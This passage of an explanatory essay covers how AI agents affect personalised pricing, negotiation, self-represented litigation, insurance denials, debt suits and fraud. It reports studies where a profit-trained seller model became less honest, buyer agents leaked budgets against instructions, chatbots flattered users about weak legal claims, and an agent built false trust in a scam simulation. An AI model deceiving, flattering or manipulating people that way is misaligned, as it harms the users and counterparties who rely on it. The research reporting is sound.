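| Ana (would pay $90) | doesn't buy | $90 | $80 | $80 |
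| Ben (would pay $120) | $120 | $120 | $110 | $100 |
| Carla (would pay $160) | $120 | $160 | $150 | $100 |
| Shop's profit | $120 | $190 | $160 | $100 |
| Customers' total gain | $40 | $0 | $30 | $90 |

Even rough estimates raise the shop's profit by a third. Ana can now afford a suitcase and Ben pays less, but Carla loses more than the two of them gain. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) found a similar pattern in a field experiment that tested prices on businesses signing up to the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. It estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 per cent over the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60 per cent of them would be better off.

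It is hard to establish how often companies use shoppers' personal data to charge them different prices. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, published early findings from a study of companies that sell pricing services, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These companies had at least 250 clients between them, and their tools could use data as detailed as a shopper's mouse movements or the goods left in an online basket. In one hypothetical example, a shopper whom the software had profiled as a new parent might see the more expensive baby thermometers first. The FTC used hypothetical examples because it had to protect the companies' confidential information, and it did not measure how often people paid different prices.

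A test later that year did find different prices. For *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), the nonprofits Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries from the same shops on the delivery service Instacart. Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was as much as 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests that December. The results can't contradict that account, because random and personalised prices look the same to anyone without the company's data. They do show that a large company could charge neighbours different amounts for the same groceries without the neighbours noticing.

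### Bargaining with someone who knows your limit

A seller's agent could combine both practices by haggling with each customer and starting with an estimate of what that customer would pay. However, off-the-shelf models have made poor use of such knowledge. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models bargain against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer had only a rough idea of the seller's, the buyer still got between 58 and 70 per cent of the gains from trade.

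Lacking information had an effect somewhat like stubbornness. In about two thirds of the trials, the uninformed agents opened with offers that the other side could not accept, and although they then gave ground, they still finished ahead. The informed agents had information that a deal was possible and seemed to settle readily. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models identified the other side's priorities but did not get better deals as a result.

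This is weak protection, because a company can train it away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to earn as much as possible as a seller. When it knew the buyer's limit, prices rose by 35 or 47 per cent of the bargaining range, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded that limit. The trained seller also became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. The buyer was an untrained copy of the same small model, so a good commercial agent would presumably resist better. But a retailer with millions of sales records would also have far more training data than the researchers did.

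A buyer's agent may reveal the most the buyer is willing to pay. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, some weaker buyer agents disclosed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid doing so, and then accepted prices above the retail price. Even agents that kept their budgets private bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budget than with the tightest. MIT Sloan describes a similar weakness in an international competition where participants' agents negotiated more than 180,000 times, and quotes the conclusion that agents can be "easily tricked into revealing their private information". Someone willing to pay up to $600 for a phone may do better to tell the agent that the limit is $450 and raise it later if necessary.

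### What the disclosure laws require

Since November 2025, New York has required companies to display this notice next to many personalised prices: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A federal judge dismissed retailers' free-speech challenge to the law that October. Companies that omit the notice risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Some prices are exempt, such as ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate the distance. In the European Union, traders have had to tell consumers about prices personalised through automated decision-making since May 2022.

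Neither rule makes the seller reveal what other people pay. In the suitcase example, Ana and Carla would see the same notice, though Ana is getting a discount and Carla is paying $30 more than she would under a single price. Carla could tell from the notice that it might be worth looking elsewhere, but she would still have to search for a better price. Both rules are also better suited to a price shown on a screen than to one that two agents negotiate over twelve messages, because it can be hard to say whether the seller's data or the buyer's poor bargaining led to the negotiated price.

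### Whether comparison shopping limits the damage

Carla could, however, go to another shop. The last column of the table shows what happens if a rival sells the same suitcase for $100 and all three customers know it. The first shop has to match that price for Ben and Carla, however much it knows about them, and its profit falls below what it would have earned with no data and no rival. If the rival personalised its prices too, the two shops could end up undercutting each other for each customer.

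There is good evidence that easier comparison lowers prices. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002) estimates that the growth of the internet cut the price of American term life insurance by 8 to 15 per cent in the 1990s, when websites began to let people compare policies. The websites did not negotiate, so an agent may be able to save its user money just by asking several sellers, even if it is not a brilliant negotiator.

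Competition can also make a gap in agent quality matter less. A mediocre agent with three written quotes for a boiler repair can do as well as an excellent one with a single quote, because the second-best offer sets the price. Competition among buyers favours the seller. In one run of *Project Deal*, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while in another run Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

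But agents do not always compare offers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and found that the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly could matter far more than making a good offer. Those models were from 2025, and telling agents to collect three quotes before accepting any might fix much of the problem. Unless users or developers give that instruction, businesses have a reason to compete on speed.

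An agent can also compare only the sellers it can reach. A large platform may fight to keep outside agents away from its customers' accounts, as Amazon did in its dispute with Perplexity. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists WhatsApp and the New York Times among other companies whose terms restrict automated access. Microsoft describes several ways the market could develop, including closed platforms that tightly control how agents interact. On such a platform, an agent might be able to compare only the sellers that the platform's owner chooses to show.

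Personal data could also weaken the protection by helping a company predict who is likely to compare prices. A shop that can recognise customers with comparison agents could charge them $100 and still charge Carla $150 if she doesn't have one. It would lose little by charging the first group less, because they would have found the lower price anyway. A shop with one price for everyone has to keep it low enough for customers who shop around, so people without agents currently get some benefit too. Personalised pricing would take that benefit away.

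For now, one simple defence against personalised pricing is to have an agent check the price again without logging in, from a browser with no history. If the second price is lower, the customer can take it. This works for products such as suitcases, but not for insurance, credit or anything else that a company will quote for only after it knows who is asking. It also fails where the best price is reserved for members who have agreed to share their data.

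## Whether cheap legal help offsets mass litigation and automated denials

Nobody can choose who sues them, and few people can change insurer in the middle of an illness, whereas a shopper who dislikes a price can often try another shop. People who couldn't afford a lawyer used to have to give up or go to court alone, and the paperwork discouraged them from going. AI can now write much of that paperwork for almost nothing, both for them and for companies that sue people by the thousand.

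### More people sue without a lawyer

People without a lawyer took part in about 11 per cent of US federal civil cases for almost two decades. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that this share rose to 16.8 per cent in the fiscal year 2025, based on records of more than 4.5 million cases, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. The number of self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about level, so many of the additional self-represented litigants would probably not have sued before, though some people may have stopped using lawyers while others started.

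Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896. Most of the growth came in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task at the start is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence, hardly changed. The figures end in September 2025, before agents became common, so they mostly reflect what people can do with a chatbot.

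Courts have more to read as a result. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which include every motion, response and order in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Part of that growth came from more cases, and part from a 38 per cent rise in entries per case, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers. Both sides seem to be writing more, as in the legal arms race that Curl and colleagues described, but cases took about as long to finish as before.

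Outcomes changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before ChatGPT and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 per cent of these cases, and clear losses for the self-represented side fell from 19 to 13 per cent. Clear wins stayed below 1 per cent. But because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Shah and Levy don't report what those settlements were worth, so they could be real compensation or small payments to end a case.

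### Polished complaints that courts dismiss

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) tried to identify which of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs had been written with AI help. The complaints were either about civil rights or under a range of other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each one on how even its sentence lengths were, how many words it contained that chatbots overuse, and how varied its vocabulary was. The main comparison leaves out complaints on standard court forms, because the form's wording hides these signs. Among the others, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

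The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about 6 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of flagged complaints and 53.6 per cent of the others. The case ended before the defendant answered in 47.8 per cent of flagged cases and 39 per cent of the others. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the flagged ones and 8.4 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, because plaintiffs won only three of the 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment.

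The score measures how a text reads, which is only a rough guide to whether its writer used AI. Someone who researched the law with a chatbot and then wrote the complaint in their own words would probably not be flagged. The comparison may therefore reflect people who paste in a chatbot's draft more than people who use AI well. It also covers only finished cases, which gives extra weight to quick dismissals.

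Cohen-Sasson's result is compatible with the small change that Shah and Levy found. If the dismissal rate is 7.5 percentage points higher for one in seven complaints than for the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

Outcomes vary widely from case to case. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Nan Zhong, a software manager who approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and found none that would sue the universities that had rejected his son. He and his son drafted the suits with AI and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. A defence lawyer told the same publication about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something with a lawyer.

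### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, filed by lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They call their study descriptive. Everybody got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it for comparison.

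Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other causes could explain the rise. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers fell behind on car loans and credit cards. The federal government also did less to enforce the law on people's behalf. By October 2025 its consumer-finance regulator had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, which left people to sue for themselves. The paper also expresses doubt that AI detectors work on legal text, though it wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented litigants.

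Debt is the weaker of the two economic and political explanations, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly become defendants, and the rise in federal court came from plaintiffs. The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to rule out, since the largest jump came in 2025, but it can't explain similar changes abroad. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings by self-represented people to judges in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 a year earlier. The court's figures don't show whether AI contributed to that increase either.

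The doubts about detectors have since gained support. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate against filings with invented citations, which AI had almost certainly helped write.

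In November 2026, Zhang, Esposito and Yang tried to isolate the cause more directly in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. They compared ordinary civil cases with petitions from prisoners, who have much less access to chatbots, in the same 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. The difference was still 5.7 points after they allowed for an earlier upward trend.

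This comparison rules out causes that affected both groups in a district, such as a change in how clerks recorded cases, but not household debt or weaker consumer enforcement, which mainly affect people outside prison. Prisoners also already filed about nine in ten of their petitions without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise.

Zhang and colleagues found that filings did not rise in California's small claims courts. Lawyers may not appear in those courts, and a claim takes a one-page form, so AI saves a claimant little work. If hardship alone were driving people to sue, small claims filings would probably have risen. The three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but the court figures do not depend on those tests.

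Together, the timing, the types of case and the small-claims figures make it likely that AI explains a good part of the rise, though nobody can yet say how much. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one had established whether AI was leading to cases that would otherwise never have come to court.

### Why more people can sue without a better chance of winning

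Zhang and colleagues model the decision to sue as a choice between hiring a lawyer, going alone and dropping the matter. Going alone is better than dropping it if

chance of winning × value of the claim > cost of preparing the case

AI lowers the cost of bringing a claim. The model keeps the chance of winning fixed, but in practice some claims are much stronger than others, and this affects who files.

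Suppose 500 people each have a claim worth $10,000. If they sue on their own, 100 of them have a 20 per cent chance of winning and the other 400 have a 5 per cent chance. If preparing a case takes $1,000 worth of effort, suing makes sense only for the first group, and 20 of them win. If AI cuts the effort to $100, suing makes sense for all 500, and 40 win. Twice as many people get their money, but the success rate falls from 20 to 8 per cent. A low success rate can therefore occur even when people who had no way to claim before are better off. But there are also 380 more lost cases, which take up the plaintiffs' time and give judges and defendants more work.

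The example assumes that people know how strong their claims are. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that this may persuade some people that a weak claim is strong. A lawyer who expects to lose usually says so or refuses the case. Chatbots are also better at citing law than at drawing out the specific facts a federal complaint needs, such as what a manager said and when. A plaintiff who leaves out those facts can lose before seeing any of the other side's documents.

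The newcomers don't seem to be mainly the poorest people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 35.9 per cent after it. The newcomers also aren't mainly habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 per cent of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2 per cent of unflagged complaints.

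Even a weak case gives a plaintiff some bargaining power if it costs the defendant money to answer. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies, warns in *AI Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) that AI-written filings without a sound basis are raising defence costs and the pressure to settle. The firm has an interest in the matter, but its warning fits the studies Galanter cited, in which insurers overpaid small claims.

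### Companies that sue by the thousand

State courts handle far more disputes than federal courts. They hear about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75 per cent of them at least one party has no lawyer (Stanford University, 2026). The roughly 18,000 extra self-represented cases a year in federal court are few by comparison, although AI may be bringing many more individuals into state courts too.

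In debt cases, the party without a lawyer is nearly always the person a company is suing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*, from July 2026, reports that fewer than 4 per cent of these defendants have a lawyer. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, which buy unpaid accounts from the original lenders and try to collect on them. One of them, LVNV Funding, is a repeat player on a larger scale than most of Galanter's examples. It filed 23 per cent of all 2025 debt cases in the four states with available data, almost five times as many cases as it filed in 2019.

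The vast majority of defendants in these suits never respond, according to the Debt Collection Lab, a research group, possibly because the court papers did not reach them or they didn't know what to do. After the company files a complaint and has the papers delivered, the defendant has a few weeks to answer. If no answer arrives, the company can ask for a default judgment, a decision in its favour because the other side did not respond. With that judgment, it can take part of the person's wages, withdraw money from a bank account or put a claim on a house. Pew Charitable Trusts describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill that she hadn't known about.

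A default judgment doesn't show that the debt was real or the amount correct. Accounts can change hands several times before anyone sues, and records can go missing on the way. A defendant may not recognise the name of the company suing them and may think the papers are a scam.

The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says technology has made these suits cheaper to bring. Debt buyers can now analyse large batches of old accounts and profit from smaller balances. "It's incredibly easy, and the marginal cost has gone down," he says in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026). The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more suit, fell from $300 to $60 in the earlier calculation about $400 accounts.

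It is uncertain how much of the recent surge is due to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, debt lawsuits rose by 98 per cent in St Louis County, Missouri, and by 68 per cent in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, while American household debt grew by about a third. AI may not explain the difference, because total debt is a poor guide to how many people stop paying, and debt buyers often sue years after a borrower defaults. LVNV may also have grown partly by buying accounts that other companies would have sued over.

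Automation doesn't have to involve modern AI either, since debt buyers were filing suits in bulk from templates and spreadsheets long before ChatGPT. A 2025 report from the National Center for State Courts suggested only that AI filing systems could be partly driving the increase. The sums that companies sue for could help identify the cause. If it is mainly cheaper filing, suits over small debts should grow fastest. If people are borrowing and defaulting more, suits over large debts should grow too.

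AI could help defendants too, because an answer to a debt suit is much simpler than a federal complaint. An agent could check whether the claim is too old, ask for proof that the company owns the debt and file the answer on time. But defendants have to know about the suit and turn to the agent before the deadline. A plaintiff has already decided to act, whereas a debt defendant may be leaving letters unopened. This may be why cheap legal help has so far shown up much more clearly among people who sue than among people who are sued.

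### Insurers' denials and patients' appeals

The outcome of a health insurance dispute also depends on whether people respond. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can appeal, first to the insurer and then often to an independent reviewer. The refusal stands if the patient does nothing.

Software can let insurers refuse claims with very little work. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program compared each test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it dealt with payment for care that patients had already received. Customers sued the company that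 summer.

In the best-known suit over an algorithm of this kind, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company stopped paying for nursing-home stays against doctors' advice by using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says that the program guides its staff but does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that the company had broken its contract, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana.

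Few people appeal health insurance denials, according to figures from the health-policy research group KFF. In 2023, private insurers that run Medicare plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials, and insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of those appealed. In plans sold on the federal marketplace for individual insurance, people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the appealed denials. KFF's figures cover every kind of denial, so they do not show how often software was responsible.

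In the Medicare plans, then, insurers reversed fewer than one denial in ten. If AI made appeals so easy that patients challenged half of all denials, and the success rate stayed the same, insurers would reverse about four in ten. The success rate would probably fall, because people with strong cases are already more likely to appeal. But even if it halved, insurers would reverse more than twice as many denials as they do now. An appeal letter could therefore be one of the most valuable things an agent writes. An appeal is also easier than a lawsuit, because the patient pays no court fee, the denial letter normally gives a reason to answer, and the patient's doctor can supply the evidence.

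Several services already write appeal letters. Fight Health Insurance does it for free, and Claimable charges about $40 and has reported that around 80 per cent of its appeals succeed. That is close to the success rate for Medicare appeals in general, although the plans and treatments differ. Claimable's figure doesn't show that its letters persuade insurers better than a patient's own would. The benefit may come mostly from getting people to appeal at all.

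Insurers might deny just as many claims even if more patients appealed. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims of $500 each. If patients get 10 reversed, the insurer keeps $45,000. If they get 40 reversed, it still keeps $30,000, because an insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it already owed. Wrongful denials stop being profitable only if appeals cost the insurer a lot to handle, or if a regulator or court adds a penalty.

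Some states now restrict who may deny a claim. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical need, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. Texas has since restricted automated denials, and Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually. A doctor did sign the refusals in the Cigna case, but requiring a signature changes little if the reviewer spends only a second on each claim. Regulators would also need to check how long reviews take and how often appeals reverse denials. State insurance laws also mostly don't apply to Medicare plans or to the many employer plans in which the employer pays claims itself.

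### How courts can shift the balance

A court can protect people who never respond, because it has to approve a default judgment before the company can collect. This check is often weak. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes overwhelmed courts that review millions of default judgments a year by hand. A later version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reports an audit of 188 California debt cases that the company had already won by default. It found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases because of serious defects, awarded less in 10 per cent, and required the company to correct errors first in 32 per cent.

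If the 4 per cent figure held for a million default judgments, 40,000 people would face wage deductions or other collection without a valid judgment against them. The sample is small and comes from one state, so the true figure could be quite different elsewhere.

The same researchers, working with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, built a program called the Default Assistant. It checks a company's documents against each legal requirement and shows the passages it relied on to a staff reviewer, who then decides. In a controlled study that simulated the court's work, reviewers using the assistant were 6 per cent more accurate and took over 25 per cent less time. The Pew Charitable Trusts cite preliminary evaluations in which reviewers made 53 per cent fewer errors and took 33 per cent less time.

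The two accuracy figures are closer than they look, because one measures correct answers and the other measures mistakes. If reviewers went from 89 to 95 correct answers out of 100, their accuracy would rise by 6 percentage points and their errors would fall by 55 per cent. Neither result comes from the court's everyday work, where staff might come to trust the assistant too much or judges might overrule it.

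This kind of help has an advantage over a personal agent because it doesn't need the defendant's attention. A defendant who never saw the court papers still benefits if a clerk notices that the company has sued for the wrong amount. But it doesn't help people whose defence doesn't appear in the documents, such as those who had already paid. And a company whose request fails because a document is missing may be able to find it and ask again.

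Better checking also makes other laws more effective. California requires debt buyers to document their claims, and Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* examined the law's effect in over 1.6 million cases from 16 counties. Default judgments for debt buyers became less common relative to those for original lenders, at least at first, but the study found no evidence that companies filed fewer suits. The defects in the later audit suggest that courts still let many faulty claims through. Virginia and Washington passed similar laws in 2026 and told their courts to verify the documents, which takes staff time unless software does part of the work.

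Courts are trying AI for other work too. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000 with Learned Hand, a company whose software does clerk-like work for judges, and Riverside County uses the software to draft research memos. The Pulitzer Center reports that the company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. Interim guidance prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing such rules, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a faster procedure, since only Congress can add federal judges.

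Who gains from court automation depends partly on which task a court automates first. Software that screens complaints from self-represented plaintiffs would save judges time, but would mostly benefit the organisations those plaintiffs sue. Software that checks requests for default judgments mostly benefits individuals. Courts with small budgets may have neither. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association says that resources vary dramatically between courts, even within one state. A defendant's protection therefore depends on what the local court can afford, even though a debt buyer can run the same filing system in every county.

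## Whether criminal networks gain more from agents than their targets do

A debt buyer needs a court's approval before it can take part of someone's wages. A fraud ring only has to persuade its victim to send money, so better court checks don't hinder it. Agents are also well suited to fraud, because much of the work is conversation.

### How a romance-baiting operation divides its work

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders about how the compounds work. 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the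 other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The work has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. Low-level workers message large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then write to the remaining targets every day, posing as a successful, affectionate friend. Once a target trusts this friend, senior staff take over. They introduce a fake trading platform, let the victim withdraw some early "profits", press for larger sums, and invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw the rest.

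In one division of about 300 people at a compound in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff contacted targets and built their trust. The other 13 per cent handled money extraction, money laundering, technology and management. The proportions may differ at other compounds, but the insiders agreed that senior specialists extract the money.

The 87 per cent is the share of staff whose work agents might take over, but syndicates had automated much less. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to draft replies, polish the tone and translate messages into languages they didn't speak. Some groups were testing ways for one worker to keep up several conversations at once. But the researchers heard of no group that had fully automated trust-building, and insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were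 still cheaper than AI.

That reason may not last, because AI work keeps getting cheaper. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) gives an indirect sign of how much the syndicates still rely on people. Burns Koven, an executive at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. Burns Koven takes this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia run the scams. It also suggests that the scams slow when those people stop work, which agents would not need to do. The dip should therefore shrink as agents take over, though it might not disappear while senior staff still extract the money.

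Those senior staff also limit what a syndicate can gain. If agents let the Myanmar division befriend five times as many people, its few extraction specialists would have five times as many victims to handle, and insiders described extraction as too important to automate. A syndicate could respond by pursuing only the richest victims, so its income might rise even if the number of victims did not.

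### A week of messages from an agent

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust as well as a person. Their 22 participants, mostly from a university community, each texted two partners for seven days. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both partners used made-up life stories and followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

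About 46 per cent of participants (roughly ten people) agreed to the agent's request, compared with 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human's. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the agent and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". A few suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

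A difference of six people is small, and the agent may not account for all of it. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, whereas workers in a compound have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The agent might have had a smaller lead over those workers, or none. The trial therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be no more persuasive than trained people.

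Installing a free app is also very different from handing over one's savings. The researchers asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show how many strangers would have answered the first message. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable. An agent would also be useful to a syndicate, or to a political influence operation that wants to run false personas, if it did about as well as a trafficked worker at a lower cost.

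### What people say they would do on the phone

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI phone scams, is a survey experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard a recording or read a transcript of a call. Across the five scam scenarios, 16.5 per cent of participants said that they would comply with the AI caller's request or were unsure.

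Compliance depended heavily on the caller's story. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary, reports that compliance reached 36.1 per cent when a cloned voice played a sister in distress. It was much lower when the request came from a supposed bank card company or email provider. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not participants thought the voice was human. The best AI voices did about as well as human callers, and the researchers conclude that the main danger today is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

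The 16.5 per cent includes people who were unsure, and participants were judging a call in a survey, when many people would not have answered a real one, so it is not the share who would lose money. Suppose a ring makes 100,000 calls and one person in ten picks up and listens. If 16.5 per cent of those 10,000 people would or might comply, a quarter of those 1,650 try to pay, and banks stop half of the payments, about 206 people lose money, or one for every 485 calls. The rates for answering, paying and blocking are guesses. The survey could also understate the danger, because no participant heard a crying voice that sounded like their own sister's.

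In an experiment by the news agency Reuters, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked on scam emails written by chatbots. The experiment did not measure losses, and someone who clicks is still several steps away from losing money.

Listening for an artificial voice offers little protection. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 recordings of scam calls and did little better than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, although they felt fairly confident. Participants in the larger study recognised AI voices about 70 per cent of the time, but they also mistook most of the human callers for AI, so they seem to have become suspicious of callers in general rather than good at detecting AI. Hanging up and calling the sister or the bank back on a known number is probably safer, because it works whether the voice is human or not.

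### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

In March 2026 INTERPOL announced that "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods." The press release (INTERPOL, 2026) gives no source for the figure. The full report, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (INTERPOL, 2026), calls it an estimate and attributes it in a footnote to a Chainalysis post from 13 January.

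Burns Koven presented the same comparison to the Senate committee the next day. Chainalysis had looked for cryptocurrency scams that had paid sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. These scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without such payments, hence the figure of 4.5. But these amounts are revenue, and INTERPOL described them as profit. A scam with $3.2 million in revenue and $2.8 million in costs would make the same $400,000 profit as one with $719,000 in revenue and $319,000 in costs.

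The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the higher revenue, because large gangs may simply buy more tools. Suppose AI makes no difference to revenue, and there are 100 large gangs earning $4 million each and 330 small ones earning $400,000 each. If 70 of the large gangs and 20 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers earn $3.2 million on average and the others about $718,000, which is almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found.

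Other figures in the testimony suggest that the size of the gangs' operations is a large part of the explanation. By the same kind of comparison, scams that used ready-made phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The gangs that buy kits were probably already running much bigger operations, since a kit is unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 688.

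The scams with visible links to AI sellers also received about nine times as many payments a day. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* takes this to mean that AI let the same operation reach more people and persuade more of them. But revenue was only 4.5 times as high, so the payments were smaller or the scams ran for less time. These figures don't show that individual victims were easier to persuade.

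The figure of 4.5 could also understate AI's effect, because Chainalysis could see only AI purchases made in cryptocurrency. A gang that paid for ChatGPT by card would count as having no link to AI. If AI does help, having its users in both groups would make the measured difference too small. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 4.5. To measure it, researchers would need to follow the same gangs before and after they adopted AI, or compare gangs of similar size.

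### What victims report to the FBI

In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), by contrast, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3 per cent, of victims' reported losses from internet crime in 2025. Americans and others reported $20.9 billion in losses in total. The averages in the table are the losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses tied to AI | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI complaints |
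|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email fraud | $3,047 million | $30 million | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | $20,700 | $39,900 |

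Across all crimes, victims who mentioned AI lost almost twice as much on average. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up about a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Average losses in the AI complaints were about 22 per cent higher than the average for investment fraud, but about 24 per cent lower than the average for romance fraud. These figures don't suggest that AI multiplies each victim's losses, though they can't show whether it helps criminals find more victims.

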